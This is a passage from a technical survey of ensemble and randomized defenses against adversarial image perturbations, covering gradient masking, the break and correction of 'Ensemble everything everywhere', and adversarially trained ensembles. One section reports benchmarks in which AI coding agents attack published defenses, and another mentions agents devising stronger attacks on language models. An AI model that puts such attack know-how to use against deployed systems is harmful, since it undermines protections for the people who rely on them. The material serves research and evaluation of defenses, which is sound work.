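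This explains why the 2020 method suited the idea so poorly. With $\eta_1 = 0.58$ and $\eta_2 = 1$, mixing helps only if $r$ is above 0.42, which means that no perturbation fools both members on nearly three quarters of the images where the first is vulnerable. The 80:20 split also could not have been the single best choice. Even if no perturbation ever fools both members, mixing one with a second that has no robustness can't give more than 50% accuracy under attack unless the first exceeds 50% alone. The SVHN ensemble had 52.0% under ARC, although its first member had only 49.0% and its second always failed under attack, so ARC must have missed some adversarial examples.

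For $M$ members sorted from the most to the least robust, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that

$$\min_{k}\ \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

The upper limit means a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. Averaging logits has no such guarantee, because one confident member can outweigh the rest. The lower limit means $M$ equally robust members can at best divide the risk by $M$, and only if the attacker can never fool two of them at once. Ten members with 50% robust accuracy each could in principle reach 95% together.

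Real networks fall far short of the best possible accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag built a randomized ensemble from three DVERGE members, each of which resisted about 87% of the examples made for the others but none made for itself. The best possible accuracy for three such members is 67%. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC, which means a single ARC perturbation fooled about 2.6 of the three members on average. Low transfer between members was again a poor predictor of robustness to an attack on all of them. Under ℓ2 attacks, eight adversarially trained networks with different random seeds were less than 3 percentage points more accurate than a single network.

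In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) extend the two-member condition to any mixture. They define an image's matching penny gap as the total probability of the members that an attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of members that one perturbation can fool together. The name comes from the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The mixture's risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. The mixture therefore has lower risk than its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

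### Training for the random draw

The bounds suggest that all the members should be about equally robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag based a training method, BARRE, on this idea. The first member gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture, including itself. The 2020 method had left the member being trained out of the attack. BARRE also adjusts the probability of choosing each member. The risk is a convex function of these probabilities, so a simple descent method finds the best values if the attack it relies on is good enough.

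The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent under ARC at 8/255. "Independent members" are adversarially trained networks with different random starting weights.

| Architecture | Members | One network | Independent members, random draw | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 |

The gains are real under this attack, but most of them come from having several adversarially trained networks to draw from, and special training adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points. BARRE with two ResNet-20 members had 44.4% accuracy. If both members were about equally robust, the formula implies $r$ was only about 5% of images, compared with the 58% on which each member was vulnerable.

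BARRE's main advantage is that it takes less computation per answer. With four members, it took a quarter of the computation of an averaged ensemble trained with MRBoost, a method for adversarially trained ensembles, and its accuracy was within 0.1 points of that ensemble's. It needs the same amount of memory, since the defender has to store every member. The accuracy figures are upper bounds, because the attack used to measure them is known to miss some adversarial examples.

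### Mixtures against the best fixed classifier

A randomized ensemble that beats its own members might still do worse than some other fixed classifier. Theoretical results seemed to conflict on whether a fixed classifier could do better. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) answered a question that the 2020 work had left open. They proved that if both sides may randomize, the game always has at least approximate equilibria, with no penalty on the attacker's changes. Other researchers had proved that fixed classifiers can be optimal. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that those results assume the defender can choose any possible classifier, while in practice the defender chooses from a limited set, such as networks of one architecture.

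Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "cat", and consider the fixed classifiers that answer "cat" whenever $p(x) > t$. On a cat photograph, the worst perturbation is the one that makes $p$ smallest, whatever $t$ is. If $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average risk of these fixed classifiers therefore equals the risk of the randomized one, so at least one threshold does as well as the average. For a randomized ensemble, this fixed classifier is a weighted vote of the same members, with a cutoff that need not be one half.

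An example by Meunier and colleagues illustrates the difference. Half the data are at 0 and have label $-1$. The other half are split evenly between $-1$ and $+1$ and have label $+1$. The attacker may move a point by up to 1. One member predicts $+1$ below $-\tfrac12$, and the other predicts $+1$ above $\tfrac12$. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, while an even mixture has a risk of 3/4, because moving a point at 0 can fool only one of them. Mixing helped because the two members were poor choices, since a classifier that always predicts $-1$ has a risk of 1/2.

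The argument fails with more than two classes, because the attacker's worst perturbation may depend on which wrong class is gaining votes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely images, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The region an attacker can reach from each image overlaps those of its two neighbors. A fixed classifier has to pick one answer in each overlap, so it can protect at most two of the five images, for a risk of 3/5. A randomized classifier can give each of the two possible answers half the time, for a risk of 1/2. For other arrangements the reduction in risk approaches 1/2, so randomization can in principle remove almost half the errors of even the best fixed classifier.

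These arrangements require images of different classes within twice the perturbation budget of each other. At a budget of 8/255, two photographs of different things could differ by no more than 16 levels in any pixel value. Such pairs must be rare. If none exist, some fixed classifier has zero risk, and randomization cannot improve on it. For image classifiers, the case for mixing therefore depends mainly on the limits of the networks people can train.

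*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) starts with a finite set of known attacks and defenses and uses linear programming to find how often the attacker should use each attack and the defender each defense. The solution is optimal only against the attacks in that set, so a new attack can defeat the defense, as ARC did with the one from 2020.

### Repeated queries

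All of these guarantees concern the chance of an error on a single query. If a perturbation fools members with a total probability of $q$, and the ensemble makes a new draw each time, the chance of at least one error in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

With $q = 0.5$, an attacker who gets five tries succeeds at least once 97% of the time. If the perturbation fools only a member that the ensemble draws 10% of the time, 22 tries give the attacker a 90% chance of success. With unlimited tries, an image is safe only if no member is vulnerable on it, so the ensemble is at best as robust as its worst member. The 2020 ensembles would end up with 0% accuracy because their second member always fails under attack. The first member alone would have kept about 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

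Whether this matters depends on the application. An attacker who wants to get one forbidden image past a filter needs only one success, while a camera that classifies many frames may tolerate occasional errors. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) advises avoiding randomness where possible and testing a deterministic version of any defense that uses it. Repetition also helps an attacker who is still exploring the system. In a simulation in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), the attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded those with inconsistent answers, which raised the attack's measured effectiveness by 16.7%.

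A defender can remove the advantage an attacker gains from repeated attempts by making the random choices once, in advance, and taking a majority vote over them for every image. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that with enough choices, this fixed classifier very probably has an adversarial loss close to that of the randomized one. But each answer then requires running the classifier many times, and the random draw was attractive because it took little computation.

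## Combining resolutions and layers of one network, 2024 to 2025

A defender using a randomized ensemble still has to train and store every member. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) of Google DeepMind instead looked for members inside one network. Their defense seemed to beat the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Three months later, another team showed that most of this robustness came from gradient masking.

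### Members inside one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a difference between human vision and image classifiers. A person never judges a single still picture, because the eye constantly makes small movements and sees less detail away from the center of its view. They therefore showed the network several degraded versions of each image at once. For a CIFAR image, the defense works as follows:

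1. Make four copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarge them all to the same size.
2. Alter each copy at random, with added noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels, and small changes in contrast and color.
3. Stack the copies into one input with 12 color channels instead of 3, and run the network on it.
4. Read a prediction from each of many intermediate layers, using a separate linear classifier trained on that layer's activations.
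5. Combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

For their main tests, they took a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers to fit the new input and classes, and trained it briefly on CIFAR images with a small learning rate. Larger learning rates gave equally good accuracy on clean images but much less measured robustness.

The noise in training had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 51 levels out of 255, far more than the attacker's budget of 8 levels. The low-resolution copies also remove much of an ordinary perturbation. If each pixel of the smallest copy is the average of 64 original pixels, changes of 8 levels with random signs mostly cancel out and shift the average by only about 1 level. But an attacker who moves all 64 pixels in the same direction still shifts it by 8. The copies therefore weaken large, smooth perturbations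 less than others, and they don't reduce the attacker's ℓ∞ budget.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based the case for using intermediate layers on a transfer experiment. They attacked the final output of a ResNet-152 and looked at what the earlier layers predicted. Only the last few layers switched to the attacker's class, while most of the others still predicted the original class. Attacks on an early or middle layer likewise affected mainly the layers near it. They concluded that an attacker would have to find a perturbation that worked across the whole network, which should be much harder.

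However, each of those perturbations targeted a single layer. Adversarial examples made for one member of DVERGE also rarely fooled the others, yet an attack on all three members reduced the ensemble's accuracy to almost zero. The layers of one network are less separate than the members of an ordinary ensemble, since each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output.

### The CrossMax rule

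To stop one confident member from outweighing the rest, CrossMax ignores the highest score for each class and uses a lower-ranked one. The idea comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

The rule first subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value any member now gives that class from every member's value, and takes the median of the results over members. When the members are layers of one network, it takes the third-highest value instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate.

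In the table, three members classify a cat photograph, and an attacker has fooled the third. The numbers are for cat, dog and ship, in that order.

| Member | Logits | After subtracting the member's highest | After subtracting the class's highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| 3 (fooled) | 0, 10, 1 | −10, 0, −9 | −10, 0, −6 |
| Combined | Mean: 2.3, 4.3, 0.3 | | Median: 0, −2, −1 |

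Averaging the logits gives dog, but CrossMax gives cat. If the attacker raised the third member's dog logit from 10 to 100, dog's lead in the average would grow, but the CrossMax scores would stay the same.

The second subtraction is harder to justify. In the example, the median would already pick cat without it. Written as a formula, the score of class $k$ is

$$s_k = \operatorname{median}_m\, \hat z^{(m)}_k \;-\; \max_m\, \hat z^{(m)}_k, \qquad \hat z^{(m)}_k = z^{(m)}_k - \max_j z^{(m)}_j .$$

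This measures how far the typical member's score for a class falls below the highest score any member gives it, rather than how likely the class is according to the members. If all three members had logits of 4, 2 and 0, every class would score 0 and tie, even though all three rank cat first. The rule works in practice because most members rank the true class first and differ in how low they score the other classes.

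The formula also hinders gradient attacks. As long as most members rank the true class, cat, first, both terms of its score are exactly 0 and stay there under small changes to the image, so the score's gradient is zero. No other class can score above 0. An attacker who follows the cross-entropy loss can therefore raise it only through the wrong classes' scores. One way is to make the members agree about how unlikely a ship is, which brings the attack no closer to success. Each wrong class's score also depends on only two members at a time, and the pair can change abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended something like this, and described a cat-and-mouse game in which the member that matters keeps changing as the attacker targets it.

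Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the steps of CrossMax separately on an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Taking the median alone left 4% accuracy under attack, and adding the first subtraction made no difference. Using both subtractions raised accuracy to 22%, but reversing their order reduced it to 0%. The whole gain thus depended on the second subtraction, which had the weakest rationale of the steps. From a similar test on their full model, they concluded that CrossMax was very probably not masking gradients by accident, though in hindsight the test on the ten networks looks more like a warning that it was.

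### The claimed robustness

The main evaluation used a version of AutoAttack meant for randomized classifiers, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A "self-ensemble" uses CrossMax to combine the layers of one network. The strongest model combined three self-ensembles from separate training runs. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Data | Model | Clean images | Under attack | Under attack, with adversarial training |
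|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-resolution network | 89.2 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-ensemble | 87.1 | 53.1 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles | 90.2 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model on RobustBench | | | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-resolution network | 65.7 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-ensemble | 65.7 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles | 67.7 | 48.2 | 51.3 |
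| CIFAR-100 | Best model on RobustBench | | | 42.7 |

The clean accuracies are for the models without adversarial training. If the results had held up, they would have contradicted a decade of experience, in which nearly all progress on such benchmarks had come from adversarial training.

The evidence behind the table was limited. Most of the figures came from only 128 images, so the 71.9% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The adversarial training was also brief and used FGSM, which can itself cause gradient masking.

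The reported accuracy also depended on how successful attacks were counted. Besides the headline figures, Fort and Lakshminarayanan listed lower accuracies for the individual attacks in AutoAttack. After the last attack, the strongest CIFAR-100 model had an accuracy of 37.3% without adversarial training and 43.0% with it. The CIFAR-10 figures were 68.8% and 72.7%. The headline figures apparently come from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise, so an image that fooled the model during the attack could still count as correct. This is a reasonable way to estimate the chance of an error on a single query, but the lead over the two RobustBench records almost disappears if the lower figures are used.

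### Perturbations that looked like the target class

The appearance of the attacks was also evidence in the defense's favor. An attack on an ordinary network usually produces what looks like meaningless noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their multi-resolution network with a large budget of 128/255, they got changes that a person could recognize. The attack turned a pear into an apple by adding an edge that divided the pear into two apples, a cloud into a snowy mountain by adding a dark outline, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky.

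They also started from plain grey images and followed the gradient toward a chosen class. With their own network, the results looked like real objects, while the best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model gave only suggestive patterns. Their network, the adversarially trained one and an ordinary one all classified an apple generated with their network as an apple. Images generated with either of the other two networks were classified as the chosen class only by the network used to generate them.

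Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. They seemed like strong evidence because gradient masking normally makes gradients useless, and following a useless gradient shouldn't produce a picture of an apple. Fort and Lakshminarayanan went further and proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. If the network relies on the same features as a person, fooling it should require changing what a person sees.

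Their paper also contains evidence against this inference. They made equally recognizable pictures by attacking ordinary ImageNet classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, although these models are not robust. To do this, they added noise and random shifts during the attack and built the perturbation from pieces at many resolutions. A plain attack on CLIP produced only noise.

The pictures can therefore come from the attack's setup rather than from the model's robustness. The defended network has noise, shifts and several resolutions built in, so every attack on it automatically uses them. A gradient averaged over them may point toward a recognizable apple and still miss a smaller, less natural perturbation that also fools the network.

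### The break and its correction

In the first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr traced the apparent robustness to gradient masking caused by the defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions. The standard remedies are to use EOT for the randomness and, as in BPDA, to replace CrossMax with a smoother function, such as the average logit. In the cat example, the average logit gives the attacker a useful gradient through all three members, including the two that still rank cat first.

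The case resembles that of ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020. ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classifying the image, and it had also withstood the attacks its inventors tried.

The first version reported that standard adaptive techniques had lowered accuracy from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. But the attack code had a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round had produced. The code limited the change to 8 levels but measured it from the start of each round instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow by up to 8 levels per round.

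Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that the largest change to any pixel value was about 15.8 levels after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160, which is enough to turn any image into uniform grey. The 1% and 4% figures therefore did not measure robustness to changes of 8 levels. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

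The corrected version appeared in February 2025. Its authors now also included Christian Schlarmann as well as Croce and Hein, the inventors of AutoAttack.

| | Before the adaptive attack (%) | First version, with the bug (%) | Corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 4 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48 | 1 | 13.6 |

The corrected figures support the original conclusion. Attacks within the proper budget removed more than 70% of the CIFAR-100 robustness and more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 robustness. Some of the remaining robustness may be real, since an undefended network would keep almost none. But the model did better under attack with 100 classes than with ten, which is odd and suggests that a better attack could lower at least the CIFAR-100 figure.

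Fort objected that the attackers had used a simple demonstration model from a public notebook. He attacked a stronger version, which combined all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and kept the changes within 8 levels. In preliminary tests, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was over 20%. This was higher than the demonstration model's accuracy, but less than half of both the accuracy originally claimed and the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model. Fort fairly called the robustness "non-trivial", but his own results contradicted the claim that the method could compete with adversarial training.

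Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as model failures, because they changed what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience a perturbed house that the model took for a road and a perturbed sea that it took for a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the model. CIFAR images are tiny and some are already ambiguous, so a change of 8 levels may well make a few of them look like another class. But two chosen images don't show how common this is. The effect also can't explain most of the drop in accuracy, because the adversarially trained model still classified far more of the images correctly at the same perturbation budget.

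The break also weakens the argument that recognizable perturbations are a reliable sign of robustness. The defended networks had perceptually aligned gradients but still lost most of their accuracy to small changes in the input.

### Newer defenses without adversarial training

Other tests since then have given little reason to expect robustness from architecture alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many kinds of image classifier and found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all those without robust training to below 10% accuracy. The differences between them were then so small that the study used weaker attacks for its main comparison.

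Several recent designs divide the work within one model among smaller networks called experts, and a router decides how much each expert contributes. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) attacked the two parts separately. The router's accuracy stayed above 50% under both PGD and AutoAttack, but the experts' accuracy fell below 4% on CIFAR-10. Giving different images to different experts evidently did not make the experts harder to fool.

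*Divided We Fall* (2025) therefore trains its experts on adversarial examples of varying strength. Its tests compute gradients through the experts, the router and the final loss together, and the model makes no random choices when it classifies. These are sensible precautions. The paper also argues that the steady fall in accuracy as attacks get stronger is inconsistent with gradient masking, but this is weaker evidence because defenses have passed such checks before and still failed.

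Researchers have also continued to imitate the eye. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a single network that concentrates on selected parts of an image. It outperformed DeiT, a standard vision transformer, under all 12 attacks its developers tried, by an average of 27%. The paper also notes that perturbations against the network are more concentrated on the meaningful parts of the image. After the 2024 case, that observation should carry little weight until someone else has attacked the model adaptively.

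Diffusion purification, a randomized defense that uses an image generator to remove perturbations before classification, has fared no better. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that it collapsed under attacks that used correctly computed gradients, even when it took a majority vote over several random runs.

*CEAR* (2026) combines members that classify under heavy random noise. It reports certified accuracy, which rests on a mathematical guarantee rather than on the failure of particular attacks, so gradient masking can't inflate it. Combining the members with a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers, worked best on MNIST at small budgets. A weighted combination that favors the more reliable members did better on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs.

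### Can AI agents break defenses unaided?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so many defenses never get an independent test. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could carry out these attacks. They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defenses with public code, but could not get most of them running within a few hours. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defenses from a course on attacking such defenses.

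The agent gets the defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return perturbed images. It succeeds if these cut the defense's accuracy to less than half its clean-image accuracy. Asking a model directly to write an attack never worked, even with eight attempts, and letting models debug their code for 30 rounds broke only three defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the task into four steps. The table shows on how many of the 51 real defenses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 version, completed each step.

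| Step | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

Most of the failures came before any attack had started. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. The agent never worked out how to fix obfuscated gradients, which is the main skill needed for most of the breaks described so far.

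Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses, but only about 13% of the real ones. Giving the models a published attack on the same defense didn't help much, so they were not just failing to think of the right idea.

The best agent at that time fell short of human experts in attacking two ensemble defenses. It lowered the accuracy of the error-correcting output codes only from 89.0% to 62.9%, although Tramèr and colleagues had brought it below 5% in 2020. It lowered the accuracy of *Ensemble everything everywhere* from 85.2% to 83.7%.

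The gap narrowed within months. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, and all the agents together broke 37%. Even a perfect attacker would probably not reach 100%, because the collection includes adversarially trained models that are unlikely to lose half their accuracy within the budget. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the figures are best read as a minimum for current agents. On a related task, *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods devised stronger attacks on language models than any of those methods, and argues that defenses should at least withstand this kind of automated search.

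## Adversarially trained and certified ensembles

Most of the ensembles described so far lost nearly all their accuracy when attacked properly. Those that kept useful accuracy at standard perturbation budgets had adversarially trained members. A smaller group has a mathematical guarantee that no attack can overturn. Both approaches also work for single networks, so how much combining networks adds is an open question.

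### Attacking the whole ensemble during training

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, asked how a defender with extra computation should spend it. They averaged the probabilities of two or more Wide ResNets and trained them together on CIFAR-10 to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \bar p_y(x)\;-\;\log \bar p_y(\tilde x)\big],$$

where $\tilde x$ is an adversarial example made with seven steps against the averaged prediction. Every update therefore attacks and trains the ensemble as if it were one network.

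They compared a pair trained this way with one adversarially trained network, a wider network with about as many parameters as the pair, and two networks that they adversarially trained separately and then averaged. The table shows accuracy in percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, after 500 steps of BIM or of a PGD variant that uses the Adam optimizer.

| Model | Clean images | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
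| One ordinary network | 95 | 16 | 4 |
| Two ordinary networks | 95 | 13 | 2 |
| One adversarially trained network | 84 | 46 | 44 |
| One adversarially trained network, double size | 85 | 47 | 47 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | | 49 | 47 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 87 | 55 | 52 |

Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that robustness comes from adversarially training the ensemble, not from ensembling adversarially trained models. That is a little too strong, since a pair of separately trained networks had 47% accuracy. However, a single network already had 44%, and doubling its size added the same 3 points as adding a second network. Training the pair together added 8 points to the single network's accuracy.

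Joint training may help because it lets members specialize in different images. Averaging probabilities weights each member's gradient by the probability it gives the true class, in training just as in an attack. A member that gives the true class more probability than the others therefore gets a larger share of the update for that image, so small early differences between members can grow. Results for a jointly trained ensemble of four are consistent with this. The ensemble classified 87.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 49% to 79% for its members alone. Under attack, it classified 49.7% correctly, compared with 24% to 44%. Grefenstette and colleagues suspected that each member is most confident on the images where it is robust, and so outweighs the others there, but they did not test this.

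The 49.7% comes from a stronger attack than those in the table. It used the members' logits and so avoided saturated softmax functions. Under 20 steps of the softmax-based attack, the same four members kept 52%, the same as two members. The table's 52% for the pair may therefore be a few points too high, and there is no sign that going from two members to four improved robustness.

### Boosting the worst-case margin

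Boosting trains members one after another, with each new member concentrating on what the earlier ones get wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, applied it to adversarial examples. Let $h_Q(x)_c$ be the share of the vote that class $c$ gets when the members have weights $Q$. Their method, MRBoost, looks for the weights that make the true class's smallest lead as large as possible:

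$$\max_Q\ \min_{(x,y),\ y'\neq y,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big[h_Q(x+\delta)_y-h_Q(x+\delta)_{y'}\big].$$

They proved that the best such ensemble classifies every training image correctly under every allowed perturbation if and only if, for every weighting of the combinations of image, wrong class and perturbation, some available classifier chooses the true class more often than the wrong one under that weighting, by at least a fixed amount.

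No member has to be individually robust to meet this condition. Suppose there are two classes, and three members each fail on a different third of the perturbations within the budget. An attacker can fool any one of them, so each has zero robust accuracy on this image. But two of the three are right at every point, so a majority vote is always correct. The condition makes the original hope for ensembles precise by replacing the assumption of independent errors with a requirement on every point the attacker can reach.

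The theory guarantees little about real networks, though. The proof bounds the gap between the ensemble and the best one by a quantity that scales as $d/\sqrt{T}$, for $d$ pixel values and $T$ members. The lead can't be larger than 1, but with 3,072 pixel values, the ensemble needs more than nine million members before $d/\sqrt{T}$ falls below 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s. Each one after the first started as a copy of the previous one, and each trained on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble so far, including itself. They also added a term to the cross-entropy loss that lowers the logits of wrong classes. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255.

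| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean images (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | 11 | 82.1 | 51.0 |
| Five ResNet-18s, trained together | 56 | 82.6 | 51.7 |
| One ResNet-152 | 58 | 82.7 | 52.3 |
| MRBoost, first member only | 11 | 81.3 | 51.9 |
| MRBoost, five members | 56 | 86.2 | 54.4 |

The boosted ensemble beat a single network of about the same size by 2.1 percentage points under attack and 3.5 on clean images. Some of the lead under attack probably comes from the new loss. That loss alone raised a single ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 51.0% to 51.9%, and the larger models in the table were trained without it.

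In the second row, five networks trained together were less than one point better than one network, whereas *Strength in Numbers* reported in 2018 that jointly training just two added eight points. Zhang and colleagues averaged logits instead of probabilities. With averaged logits, every member's logits receive the same gradient, so nothing encourages the members to specialize, and the attacker's gradient reaches each member without passing through a separate softmax. Both differences would shrink the ensemble's advantage, but the architectures and training schedules also differed, and nobody seems to have run a comparison that separates these causes.

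Zhang and colleagues tested their boosted ensembles with only 20 steps of PGD. They ran AutoAttack on their single networks, where accuracy was typically 3 to 5 points lower than under PGD, and in one case at least 15 points lower. The 54.4% is probably too high by a similar amount, though the ranking may still hold. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* states that margin boosting did not improve on the best earlier methods, including DVERGE. That is hard to reconcile with results at the standard budget, where eight DVERGE members without adversarial training kept about 11% accuracy.

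### When two members beat one

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, set out to prove that two networks do better than one. Their theorem concerns "ambiguous pairs", two images that are close together but belong to different classes. Adversarial training flattens the loss, so a classifier that labels one image in a pair correctly tends to give the other the same label.

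The theorem assumes simple fully connected networks whose loss has limited curvature. It also assumes that a network is more confident about the image it gets right than about the one it gets wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that it classifies a given image of the pair correctly in this way. In the proof, the chance that it gets only the first image right is $q=p-p^2/2$, and the chance that it gets only the second right is the same. The expected error rates then work out as

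$$\text{one network: } 1-q, \qquad \text{two networks: } 1-3q^2 .$$

The improvement comes from cases where the two networks get different images right. On each image, the confident correct answer outweighs the less confident wrong one, so the average gets both right. If the networks get the same image right, the average does no better than either of them. The pair has the lower error if $q>1/3$, which requires $p$ to be above about 42.3% (the paper rounds up to 42.5%). At $p=50\%$, one network misclassifies 62.5% of these images and the pair misclassifies 57.8%.

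This calculation covers only two networks, treats their successes as independent, and assumes the images are fixed. The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who sees both networks before choosing the image, so it better explains why averaging helps on hard images than why it should help against attacks.

The method they derive from it, iGAT, fine-tunes an existing ensemble:

1. Run PGD against the whole ensemble.
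2. Give each resulting example to one member, chosen at random but with better odds for members that assign the true class a higher probability. With eight members, the top-ranked one gets it half the time.
3. Add a penalty, whenever the ensemble is wrong, on the highest probability that any member gives to any class.

So each member trains on the hard images it already classifies relatively well. In one test, assigning these images to the weakest member instead lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.3% to 41.3%. The table shows accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255 for eight ResNet-20s with averaged probabilities. CLDL and SoE are two other ensemble training methods.

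| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | CIFAR-100 before | CIFAR-100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| DVERGE | 39.2 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| CLDL | 37.0 | 37.1 | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| SoE | 32.7 | 34.5 | 15.9 | 16.2 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 17%, but the 17% is a relative gain, for ADP under PGD. Only one gain in this table exceeds 2 percentage points, and CLDL got worse on CIFAR-100. The starting figures for ADP and DVERGE are also far above what those methods achieve alone at this budget, so these versions must have included some adversarial training.

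More importantly, Deng and Mu compared ensembles only with other ensembles. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 42.0% accuracy under attack. Their attack was different, and probably weaker than AutoAttack, but the result still makes it hard to claim that eight members are much better than one.

### Against single networks of the same size

The RobustBench records that *Ensemble everything everywhere* tried to beat in 2024, 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, both belonged to single adversarially trained networks. The ensembles in this section score well below those figures. But the record holders are also much larger, and the leaderboard doesn't adjust for computation, so it can't show which design is more robust for the same amount of computation.

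Ensembles do slightly better in the controlled comparisons. With roughly equal numbers of parameters, they led by 5 points in 2018 and 2 points in 2022, both under attacks weaker than AutoAttack. Changing only the loss function raised a single large network's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.1% to 52.1% and added less than 5% to training time. A defender who has enough compute for five networks would probably do better to start with improvements like that one.

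### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts use a learned router, or gate, instead of a fixed average. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, tested whether this helps against attacks. Their networks label every pixel of a traffic scene. One expert was trained on city streets and the other on highways, both without adversarial training.

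The score, from 0 to 100, is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. All figures are for models based on the DeepLabv3+ network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on all the data | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Two experts, averaged | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| Best mixture of experts | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |

Pavlitska and colleagues concluded that mixtures are more robust than ensembles in most cases. Mixtures did have an advantage under FGSM, but every model they tested fell below 3 points under ten-step PGD, so none would be usable under attack. The best mixture also did worse than the single network (1.1 against 3.6) when the attacker applied the same perturbation to every image.

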